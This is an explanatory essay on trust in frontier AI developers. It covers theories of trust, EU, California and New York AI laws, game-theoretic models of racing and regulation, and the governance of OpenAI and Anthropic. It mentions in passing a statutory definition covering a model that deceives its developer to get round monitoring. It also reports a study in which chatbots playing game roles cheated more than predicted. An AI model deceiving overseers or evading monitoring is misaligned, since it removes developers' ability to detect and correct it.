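# Trusting AI Developers Without Regulation, and How Trust in Companies Compares With Trust in Governments

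## What does it mean to trust an AI developer?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They choose which dangers to test a model for, what result would count as too dangerous, and whether to release the model. For most of the industry's history, they made these choices under rules they wrote and enforced themselves, which is called self-regulation. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have since put some of the rules into law. The companies still decide a great deal themselves, so people who use AI, or who live among others who use it, have to judge how much to trust them.

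A person who asks a chatbot whether she can safely combine two medicines can, with some effort, check the answer against the leaflet in the box. She cannot see how the developer tested the model on medical questions, whether the testers also found that it would help a stranger make a poison, or whether anyone has stolen its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. A published test report would only partly help, because she would still need to know whether the tests were hard enough and which results the company left out. The developer knows far more about the risks of its product than users or regulators do, which economists call information asymmetry. But the developer's knowledge has gaps too, since some capabilities are discovered only after release.

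### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People can depend on the weather or a chair without trusting it in any interesting sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives these examples and reports wide agreement among philosophers that trust is more than this kind of dependence. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting someone also means relying on their good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they were relying on his habits and not on his concern for them. Baier first defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

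Reliance is depending on someone or something to behave predictably, whatever the motive. Trust is depending on someone to act well towards you when you cannot check or compel them. A customer who expects a developer to block lethal advice because lawsuits are expensive relies on the developer. If she expects the same conduct even where nobody could find out, she also trusts it. Most people do some of both. In Baier's example, customers count on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and they also trust him to want them unharmed. She adds that he may want this only as long as it does not get in the way of making more money, a proviso that matters a good deal for AI companies.

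Baier also treats trust as a three-part relation, in which one party trusts another with something valued. "Trusting OpenAI" could therefore mean trusting it with private conversations, with the accuracy of medical answers, or with deciding how much risk of a biological attack a society should run. A reason to trust it with one of these is not a reason to trust it with the others. Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He may mean well, but nobody entrusted him with that decision. The same complaint applies to a developer that weighs catastrophic risks on behalf of people who never became its customers, even if it weighs them carefully.

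The political theorist Russell Hardin explained trust without requiring good will. He described it as "encapsulated interest," meaning that one person trusts another because she believes he has his own reasons to take her interests into account, typically because he wants their relationship to continue. This gives a paying subscriber grounds to trust an AI company, because she can cancel. It gives much weaker grounds to someone who has no account with the company and whom a stranger harms with the model's help, since only courts, regulators and bad publicity give the company a reason to consider her interests. Anyone who follows Baier will want to know what a company's leaders would do when safety and profit conflict, while a follower of Hardin will look at how the company earns its money and who can hurt it.

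Neither account implies that more trust is better. The philosopher Onora O'Neill's central point is that the aim should be well-placed trust, which means trusting those who deserve it and refusing to trust the rest. An advertising campaign that doubled a company's approval rating would increase trust in the company without making it more trustworthy.

Trustworthiness is whatever would make the trust well placed. The standard division in organisational research, from Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, has three parts: ability, benevolence and integrity. Knowles and Richards (2021) explain in *The Sanction of Authority* that, under this scheme, someone deciding whether to trust another party asks whether it can deliver, intends to deliver, and sticks to its principles consistently enough to make delivery likely.

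For a frontier developer, ability means finding dangerous capabilities before release, building safeguards that withstand determined misuse, and preventing theft of the model's weights. Even a well-intentioned company can fail at these tasks. Nobody can yet prove that a large model lacks a given capability, so a model may still have one that testers looked for and did not find.

A developer is benevolent if the people in charge would give up revenue, or a lead over a rival, to spare others harm. Benevolence is the hardest part of trustworthiness to observe, because a company that cares about others and one that is merely prudent behave alike as long as safety is good for business.

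Integrity is easier to check. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and outsiders can compare a developer's conduct with its framework. But a company may keep all its commitments because it made very limited ones.

Knowles and Richards have a reservation about using this scheme for AI, because Mayer and his colleagues designed it for people who work together, and it is odd to credit a machine with benevolence. Crediting the developer with benevolence is less odd, but still somewhat odd, because a company's "benevolence" is shorthand for the intentions of its current leaders and the incentives they have set up. Both can change when those leaders leave.

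### Handing the judgement on

The woman with the two medicines cannot assess any of these qualities herself, so she relies on others to judge them. This delegated trust usually involves several parties. She relies on the company for the model's safety. The company may bring in an auditor, who can read test results but sees mainly what the company chooses to show. A regulator can demand more if it has the legal power and employs people who understand the material. The legislature sets the regulator's powers and budget, and as a voter she has a little influence over the legislature.

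At each step the judgement passes to somebody with different interests, which is the reason for having the chain. Information is also lost at each step, so the voter knows almost nothing about the original test. But she can ask easier questions, such as whether the auditor depends on the company for its fees and whether the regulator has ever penalised anybody. A newspaper reader can form a view on those, but could do nothing with the raw results of a biosecurity evaluation. The voter still has to trust someone, and a failure at one step can undo sound work at the others. For example, an able regulator learns little from an auditor who saw only what the company selected.

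Knowles and Richards base their theory of public trust on this kind of delegation. They argue that no stage of the common account of trust fits the public. In that account, a user examines a particular AI system, forms a belief about it, decides to take a risk and then acts. But members of the public lack the expertise to form the belief, and often do not know that they are dealing with AI. They cannot weigh risks that they do not understand, and they make no real choice to act, because AI is built into services that they already have to use. Knowles and Richards therefore describe the public as "subject to AI" and not as users of it. It follows that public distrust will not discipline companies through the market, because people cannot stop using the services.

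Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, Knowles and Richards argue that people in complicated societies trust the system to have mechanisms that keep its members in line. Such a system needs signs that people can recognize, such as the white coat that marks a doctor in a hospital. It also needs norms, visible sanctions for those who break them, and someone with the power to impose the sanctions. If rule-breakers go unpunished, the norms lose their legitimacy, and the signs then stop meaning anything. Knowles and Richards use "institution" to mean this whole arrangement of rules and enforcement, and they warn readers not to confuse it with the companies.

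Contrary to some familiar advice, they argue that explaining to the public how a model works does nothing for public trust and may damage it, because it implies that each citizen should judge the model for herself. They say companies should write documentation for expert auditors, who can certify a system or refuse to, and harmful systems should be publicly withdrawn from use. In their view, a company's own certificates can't replace the auditors', because trust would then still depend on the good will of powerful organisations.

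Knowles and Richards argue from theory and did not test whether certification makes people more trusting. They were also writing in 2021, before millions of people began knowingly choosing to use chatbots. That change weakens the claim that the public never adopts AI, but not the rest of the argument, because even willing users cannot inspect a developer's safety tests. A more serious difficulty is that the theory explains what makes the public trust a system, but not when that trust is justified. An agency that holds hearings and issues seals of approval may appear to work while the industry covertly influences its decisions. Knowles and Richards ask for a regulatory system that visibly functions, while O'Neill's standard emphasizes whether it functions at all. Knowles and Richards acknowledge part of this problem when they recall the congressional hearings on Facebook, which they believe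 exposed how little elected officials knew about the technology.

### Do users have to trust developers?

Users who cannot check on an AI developer may have to rely on it, but they do not necessarily trust it. Having to rely on a developer is a fact about their options, while trust concerns their reasons for relying on it. Baier gives the example of a shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, but they do so with suspicion and anxiety because they no longer trust the shop. Similarly, a patient whose doctor consults an AI model may have no practical alternative to depending on the developer, but we can't infer anything about the developer's merits from that.

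People can only partly choose whether to depend on AI developers. The woman with the medicines could have asked a pharmacist instead. She has far less say over the model her bank uses, and no say over whether a stranger uses a model to attack her hospital's computers. She is least able to avoid depending on developers when it comes to catastrophic harms, which are also the harms she has the least evidence about.

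Even if a user will keep depending on a developer either way, whether she trusts it affects what she does next. A person who trusts the developer has a reason to stop checking, while one who merely relies on it has a reason to get a second opinion, hold back sensitive information and vote for inspections. Companies also benefit when others mistake dependence for trust, because a large number of users then looks like evidence of confidence in the company, when it is actually evidence that the product is useful and perhaps that users lack alternatives.

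People can clearly have good reason to trust without inspection. Baier observes that they trust pilots and doctors with their lives and hardly feel reckless. But pilots and doctors work under licences, examinations and investigations, so the example supports Knowles and Richards at least as much as it supports taking professionals at their word. A track record can also be a reason to trust. It is good evidence about frequent, modest failures such as wrong answers about medicines, because years of use would expose a bad product, but it is poor evidence about rare disasters. If a developer's practices carried a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of three years in a row without one would be 0.98³, or about 94 per cent, so an observer would learn very little from three quiet years. Trust that a developer will avoid such disasters therefore needs reasons beyond the absence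 of disaster so far, which is why so much of the argument concerns who writes the safety rules and who enforces them.

### From company promises to binding law

Several arrangements fall between a company that polices itself and a state that licenses every product, and people often use "self-regulation" for more than one of them. These arrangements differ in who has to be trusted and for what.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What follows a breach |
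|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-regulation | The company | The company | Criticism, lost customers, departing staff |
| Voluntary government review | The company | A public body, with whatever access the company grants | Nothing automatic |
| Independent industry self-regulation | An industry body | The staff of that body | Public findings, or referral to a regulator |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | An industry body, under a government agency | The body, with the agency above it | Fines or exclusion from the trade |
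| Legally binding company frameworks | The company, on subjects that a statute lists | A public office | Civil penalties |
| Binding standards | The legislature or a regulator | A regulator | Fines, recalls, refusal of permission to sell |

*Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (BBB National Programs, 2026) distinguishes reviewing a model from holding its developer accountable. A 2026 White House executive order set up a scheme in which frontier developers may give the government limited access to a model shortly before release, for national security and cybersecurity tests. Such a review lets the two sides exchange information, but BBB National Programs argues that accountability usually also requires standards, independent evaluation, and some way of comparing conduct with commitments. It wants an independent industry body to supply these, and it has an interest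 in that recommendation because it runs such bodies in other fields. The distinction is still sound, because a developer that hands over a model for testing and then ignores the results has cooperated fully with a voluntary review.

Some law applies even at the top of the table. BBB National Programs points out that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, already uses its general powers to act against deceptive claims about AI. No law requires a company to make or keep a voluntary safety commitment, but a company that advertises one while breaking it may be deceiving its customers.

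### Which duties bind developers in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model against theft. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers for breaching them began a year later. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers may sign a code of practice that fills in the detail, but the duties apply whether or not they sign.

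California and New York chose legally binding company frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the state's Attorney General enforces it with a civil penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Since January 2026, the law, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, has required large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the other main duties: transparency reports, reports of critical safety incidents, and protection for whistleblowers.

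As of December 2026, companies are preparing for New York's counterpart, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and applies its heavier duties only to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. California uses the same two thresholds, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) highlights that New York allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days.

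Of the three parts of trustworthiness, the New York statute mostly enforces integrity. A large developer still chooses its own risk thresholds, but it must publish how it sets them, how it tests its models, how it secures their weights and how it uses outside assessors. If it breaks this framework or misleads the public about complying with it, it faces a penalty of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and up to 3 million for each later one. For a company just over the statute's revenue threshold, 1 million dollars is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

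The Act sends information to the state but gives users rather little of it. Large developers must send a state office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. Those summaries and the incident reports are exempt from New York's freedom of information law, though from 2028 the office will publish anonymised, aggregated figures once a year. Companies may black out trade secrets in what they publish if they describe and justify the cuts, and private citizens cannot sue under the Act. The Act also defines incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury, unless the model deceived its developer to get round monitoring in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk, or the harm reached catastrophic scale. A user who relies on this law is therefore delegating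 trust to the office and depending on its competence.

The legislators knew they were leaving some decisions to the companies. In the findings of the RAISE Act, they wrote that voluntary frameworks had become industry practice, that not all developers disclosed enough, and that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". *California SB 53* (2025) contains the same admission. Neither statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. Developers also decide for themselves how strict to make their safeguards, whether to pause training, and whether to give American government testers access before release.

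Since October 2026 the changes have mainly concerned enforcement. On 10 November, New York opened the portal where large developers must register (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). A week later the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will impose similar duties, plus independent compliance audits, from the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

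Congress could still override state AI laws. In early December the country had no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The Trump administration had spent a year trying to displace state rules through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The original version of the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting obligations on developers. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, began rewriting it. According to a report cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*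 (2026), her version would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one.

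## Do developers' own incentives make them trustworthy?

The new laws let frontier developers choose many of their own safeguards, so much depends on what a company gains or loses by being careful. If Hardin is right that people can trust someone who has his own reasons to consider their interests, they could trust a developer that benefits from protecting them, even if it isn't virtuous.

### The case that incentives are enough

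According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits the company's commercial success to its aim of building safe AI, because businesses want models they can easily control and understand. A bank that pays for a model every month can leave after one embarrassing failure, and other banks will hear why. A developer that hopes to sell to banks for twenty years has more to lose from a scandal than it could gain from one hurried release.

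Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, supports part of this argument with a mathematical model in which one developer sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Only the agencies directly bear the cost of such accidents, but the developer still has a reason to make its model safer, because the agencies will pay more for a model that causes them less trouble. However, the developer has to bargain over the fee, so it collects only part of the value that its safety work creates and may spend too little on that work. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result supports Amodei on faults that a paying customer would notice, such as rude or misleading answers.

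Courts can make a company pay for harm to people who never bought anything from it. The families of people killed in the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting have sued OpenAI for negligence, claiming it failed to act on warnings from its automated safety systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. The sums can be large, as when Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to 18 billion dollars to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. An insurer that might have to cover such a payment has a reason to inspect a developer before insuring it and to charge careless developers more.

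Employees can also punish a company by leaving, since researchers who can build frontier models are scarce. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, writes that Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI because they were worried about safety. Staff also see problems long before journalists or officials do, and one of them can warn the public.

Finally, nobody understands a model better than the company that trained it. An engineer who notices a flaw during training may be able to fix it the same afternoon. A regulator would have to hear about the flaw, understand it and write a rule, and by then the company might have moved on to another model. On this view, outside rules mostly add delay and may push a company to spend money on older dangers instead of the ones its engineers are worried about.

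These pressures reinforce each other, since a developer could lose its customers, a court case, its insurance and its best staff after a single bad failure. But they work only if somebody finds out about the failure and can penalize the company for it. Similarly, the company's superior knowledge helps outsiders only if the company has a reason to act on it.

### When skipping a precaution pays

A developer's financial incentive to take a precaution depends heavily on how likely outsiders are to discover that it didn't. Suppose a precaution, such as an extra round of testing, costs 200 million dollars. If the company skips it, there is a 5 per cent chance that outsiders find out, and discovery would cost the company 2 billion dollars in fines, damages and lost business. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 2 billion, or 100 million dollars. A company that cares only about money will skip the precaution,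 because doing so saves 200 million dollars and loses 100 million on average.

If the chance of discovery is 30 per cent, the expected penalty rises to 600 million dollars and the precaution pays for itself. It breaks even at a 10 per cent chance of discovery. The company's leaders and values could be the same in both cases, and the only difference is how well outsiders can see what it does. Heavier fines could replace better detection, but at a 5 per cent chance of discovery the total penalty would have to exceed 4 billion dollars.

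This calculation includes only what the company pays, which may be far less than the harm it causes. If a criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack on a hospital's computers, the hospital may never learn which model he used, and its losses do not appear in the developer's accounts. Economists call such a cost an externality.

A disaster could also be larger than the company's ability to pay. Suppose another $200 million precaution would cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It would save society $500 million on average, so it is worth buying. But if the company has only $50 billion to lose before it goes bankrupt, the precaution saves the company only $50 million on average. Tougher liability law cannot fix this, because a court cannot collect money that a company does not have. Insurance covers losses only up to the policy's limit, and insurers set prices from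 records of past losses, which do not exist for AI catastrophes.

A company can also lower the 5 per cent chance of discovery by running fewer tests, because that leaves fewer embarrassing documents for a court to find. Whistleblower protections like California's tend to raise that chance.

The example also leaves out some reasons why a company might be more careful than the arithmetic suggests. Managers have consciences, and some would pay for the test even if nobody could find out they had skipped it. A scandal could also cost far more than 2 billion dollars. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* puts Anthropic's expected market value at 1.5 trillion dollars. If a scandal knocked 1 per cent off that, shareholders would lose 15 billion, and even a 5 per cent chance of discovery would mean an expected loss of 750 million, more than enough to justify the precaution. A very valuable company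 therefore has strong reasons to avoid scandals that investors would understand and care about. But much of its value depends on the hope that it will stay ahead of rivals, so delay is expensive too.

### How competitors hurry each other

Suppose that skipping the 200-million-dollar test also brings the launch forward by a few weeks, and launching before a rival is worth 500 million dollars. The company now gains 700 million by skipping the test, so a 30 per cent chance of discovery, with its expected penalty of 600 million, no longer deters it. The rival has the same reason to skip its own test.

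*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) models this problem as a game in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. If both choose safe, each earns 1 point. If only one chooses unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. If both choose unsafe, each earns 2. Unsafe development therefore earns more points in every round, whatever the other company does. The company that makes the most progress also wins 100 points at the end. The only drawback of unsafe development is a risk that builds up with each unsafe choice and takes effect later.

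Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reports that Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind have both said that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone. This is convenient for them to believe, but economic models suggest it can be true.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers who each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A developer that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys the business of all of them. Each developer counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. In the model, the competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. If a common rule bound all three to the speed that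 served their joint interests, the same progress would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent.

Gan took the assumptions of 18 months and 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the competition so that developers would choose that speed. The model therefore cannot show that real companies are racing this fast, but it can be used to estimate how much the competition would matter if they were. On average across two methods of calculation, the contest for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, and each developer's disregard for the others' losses accounts for the rest. If the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's share falls to 44 per cent.

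Gan also finds that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all developers, because its rivals only partly slow down in response. In the model, safety audits alone do not slow the race. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It sets no limit on speed, so each company would still gain as much as before from going faster.

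Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about self-interest. They ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without any government. In their model, each company can change its speed at any moment and can see the other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. Once the leading company gets ahead of what is known to be safe, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

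The outcome depends on how large that risk is:

- If the risk is low, both companies race, because the extra profit from faster progress outweighs the danger.
- If the risk is moderate, both racing and restraint can last. Each company will hold back if it expects the other to do so, and race if it expects the other to race.
- If the risk is high, racing against a rival who never slows down stops being worthwhile, so a race at full speed cannot last.

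These boundaries have exact formulas. Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival improves, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Restraint becomes possible once the effective risk of disaster reaches (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth the two companies give up by slowing down together. Racing stops being stable once the risk exceeds (1 − g)α, which is larger because a company that slows down alone also loses ground to its rival. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

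Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with these values and a risk of 0.9. Both companies would be better off if both held back. But if the rival will race regardless, a leader that slows down for a while gets about 1.5 per cent less than if it raced at once. Both companies can keep holding back in such a case if each threatens to race as soon as the other does.

That threat works only if cheating is visible. When Fudenberg and Koh let companies hide new capabilities until release, a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, restraint ends if the delay is long enough. Frontier developers do keep models in-house before releasing them. The companies in the model also know exactly how dangerous their work is, but real companies disagree about this, and one that believes the risk is low will race even if it is wrong.

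Both papers leave out harm to everyone else. In their models, the risk of a disaster slows companies down only because a disaster would destroy their own profits. If an AI system helped someone start an epidemic and its developer stayed in business, nothing in either paper's model would make the developer more careful. Cooperation between competitors can also serve their interests at other people's expense. Olson reports that White House adviser David Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have repeatedly pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead.

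### A game with users, developers and regulators

If competition makes carelessness profitable, a regulator could make it less so by fining careless companies. But regulators have their own interests too. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) modelled users, developers and regulators in one game to see when all three would behave well. They used evolutionary game theory, which assumes that people copy whoever is doing better than they are instead of calculating the best strategy.

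In each round, a user decides whether to adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to build it safely, and a regulator decides whether to enforce the rules. The table shows what each earns when the user adopts, using one set of values from the paper. A safe system is worth 4 to the user and an unsafe one is worth 4 × ε, where ε is below 1 and is negative if the system does more harm than good.

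| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4 × ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | 4 × ε | 4 | 4 |

A safe developer loses 0.5, and an unsafe developer loses 1.5 if the regulator enforces the rules. The regulator loses 0.5 by enforcing them, plus another 0.5 when it has to punish someone. If the user does not adopt, nobody earns anything, but a safe developer and an enforcing regulator still take their losses.

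The basic version of the game ends badly because a regulator earns more by not enforcing, whatever the developer does (see the regulator's column), so regulators gradually stop. Developers then earn 4 by being unsafe and 3.5 by being safe, so they stop taking care. Users keep adopting AI if even an unsafe system is useful to them, and otherwise they give up on it. A larger fine wouldn't change this outcome, because no regulator would impose it.

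One of two remedies Alalawi and colleagues try is to pay regulators a bonus for catching unsafe developers. If the bonus is more than the cost of enforcing and punishing, regulators enforce the rules and developers become safe. Regulators then have nobody to catch, so they stop earning bonuses and stop enforcing. Developers become careless again, and the cycle restarts. In some simulations this cycle went on indefinitely, and in others users never came to trust the system.

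In their analysis of the bonus, Alalawi and colleagues also list a stable state in which users trust, developers are safe and no regulator enforces the rules. This appears to be a mistake, because under their formula a developer who faces no enforcement always gains by dropping safety.

The more successful remedy is to let users see how regulators behave and adopt a system only if its regulator enforces the rules. A regulator that doesn't enforce them then earns nothing, because in this game its funding depends on people using AI. One that does earns 3.5 when developers are safe. Under these payoffs, trust and safe development can last if the penalty for unsafe work exceeds the cost of safety (here 1.5 against 0.5) and the regulator's funding exceeds the cost of enforcement (4 against 0.5). When Alalawi and colleagues raised the cost of enforcement to 5, the remedy failed. Users who insisted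 on good regulation then also missed out on unsafe systems that would still have helped them.

The second condition could be hard to meet for frontier AI, since testing the largest models takes expensive computers and people whom the developers also want to hire. The game also assumes that users will stop using a badly regulated product, and Knowles and Richards doubt that the public can do this. A regulator's budget usually comes from a legislature rather than depending on how many people use chatbots, so voters would have to punish bad regulators. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the race between developers, which would give developers more to lose by acting safely than the game assumes.

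Later papers by overlapping groups of researchers fill some of the gaps. Users need a way to learn whether a regulator is doing its job, so *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who investigate developers or regulators and report what they find. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) replaces the simple imitators with chatbots playing the three roles. The chatbots trusted less and cheated more than the standard theory predicts, and users' conditional trust sometimes made cooperation worse. The results varied by chatbot, so they are weak evidence about how people or companies would act.

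In the 2024 game, trusting a system means using it. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead defines trust as checking less often, which is closer to the way people use the word. Its users deal with the same developer over many rounds, and each check lowers their payoff. One kind of user checks every time until the developer has behaved well for three rounds in a row, then checks only a quarter of the time.

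The game can settle into three outcomes: people avoid unsafe AI, people widely use unsafe AI, or people widely use safe AI. Bashir and colleagues conclude that widespread use of safe AI requires penalties larger than the cost of safety, and checks easy enough for users to make at least occasionally. In one of their simulations, however, the penalty was only a fifth of the cost of safety, and developers still became safe when checking took very little effort. When checking took moderate effort, developers alternated between safe and unsafe work, and when it took more, they became unsafe and users gave up on AI. Easy checking can therefore partly make up for weak penalties, but only for faults that users can check themselves, such as wrong answers about medicines.

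### OpenAI's nonprofit board

In all these models, a developer is a single actor that wants money. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to avoid being this kind of developer by giving people who do not profit from the company power over those who do. If such an arrangement worked, outsiders would have less need for fines and inspectors.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped investors' returns, and left the nonprofit's board in charge. The board's duty was to the mission of building AI that benefits humanity, and it could dismiss the chief executive even if investors objected.

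On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman, its chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days. Two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined it.

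The board had full legal authority, but it could not run a company whose staff were about to quit. The episode also complicates the hope that employees will act as a check on recklessness, because they used their enormous power to restore the chief executive. Many may have thought the board had made a mistake, but many also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued the company at about 86 billion dollars.

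Toner and McCauley concluded in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves* (*The Economist*, May 2024) that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They had joined OpenAI's board hoping that the company's structure could be a model for others. They wrote that Altman's conduct had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety procedures, and that senior leaders had privately brought them serious complaints about him. They called on governments to start regulating, but warned that badly designed rules could burden small companies and protect large ones.

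Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later. As new directors, they had commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. After interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents, its lawyers found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Taylor and Summers added that in six months of almost daily contact with the company they had found Altman forthcoming. They also said they supported effective regulation of advanced AI.

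The two sides were mostly arguing about different things. Taylor and Summers disputed why the board dismissed Altman and whether it should have. Even if they were right on both points, the directors had acted within their discretion, as WilmerHale found, and still could not enforce their decision. This supports Toner and McCauley's claim about the weakness of self-governance.

But one failure does not prove that no board could succeed. The directors gave the staff almost no explanation, and a better-prepared board with specific evidence might have kept more of them on its side. Readers also had little independent evidence, because Toner and McCauley had lost the fight they were describing, while Taylor and Summers were vouching for a company they helped to run, which published only a summary of the review.

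In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025, it turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the power to appoint the directors. The attorneys general also secured conditions, including a safety committee that can stop the release of a model. The nonprofit kept control largely because public officials had the legal power to insist on it, so OpenAI is a poor example of a company's structure replacing outside rules.

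Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, also sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that he lost because he sued too late. His lawyer has said Musk will appeal.

### Anthropic's trust and the stock market

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation well before OpenAI became one. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold a special share meant to let them elect a majority of the board. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the share pays the trustees nothing and they cannot sell it, so they neither gain nor lose when the company's value changes. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves and would have to choose directors willing to do it.

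HeadTopics reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors outright and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but a board committee must consent to the choice. HeadTopics expects the founders to control this committee, and The Standard reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, will sit on it. If the founders do control the committee, the trust can be sure of only three votes, one short of a majority, when it disagrees with them.

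The founders also have a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, leaving the rest to public investors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run Anthropic only once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

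This arrangement protects Anthropic from impatient shareholders. The Straits Times quotes the prospectus, which describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders will be free to turn down profitable but dangerous projects if they are as careful as they claim, but if they are not, shareholders will be unable to stop them, and the trust may be unable to as well. Meta's founder also has voting control, and The Straits Times notes that the company for years resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety before it agreed to its settlement. Protecting a company from its investors gives more power to whoever is in charge, so outsiders still have to judge those people.

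The law requires Anthropic's directors to consider the people the company affects, but Delaware allows only shareholders with a large enough stake to sue them for failing to do so. A person harmed by a model therefore cannot sue the directors under this duty. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told HeadTopics that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

Listing on a stock exchange brings that test closer, because public investors expect returns. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed its listing while putting safety first. Safety may not have been the only reason, since OpenAI had already said in June that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company.

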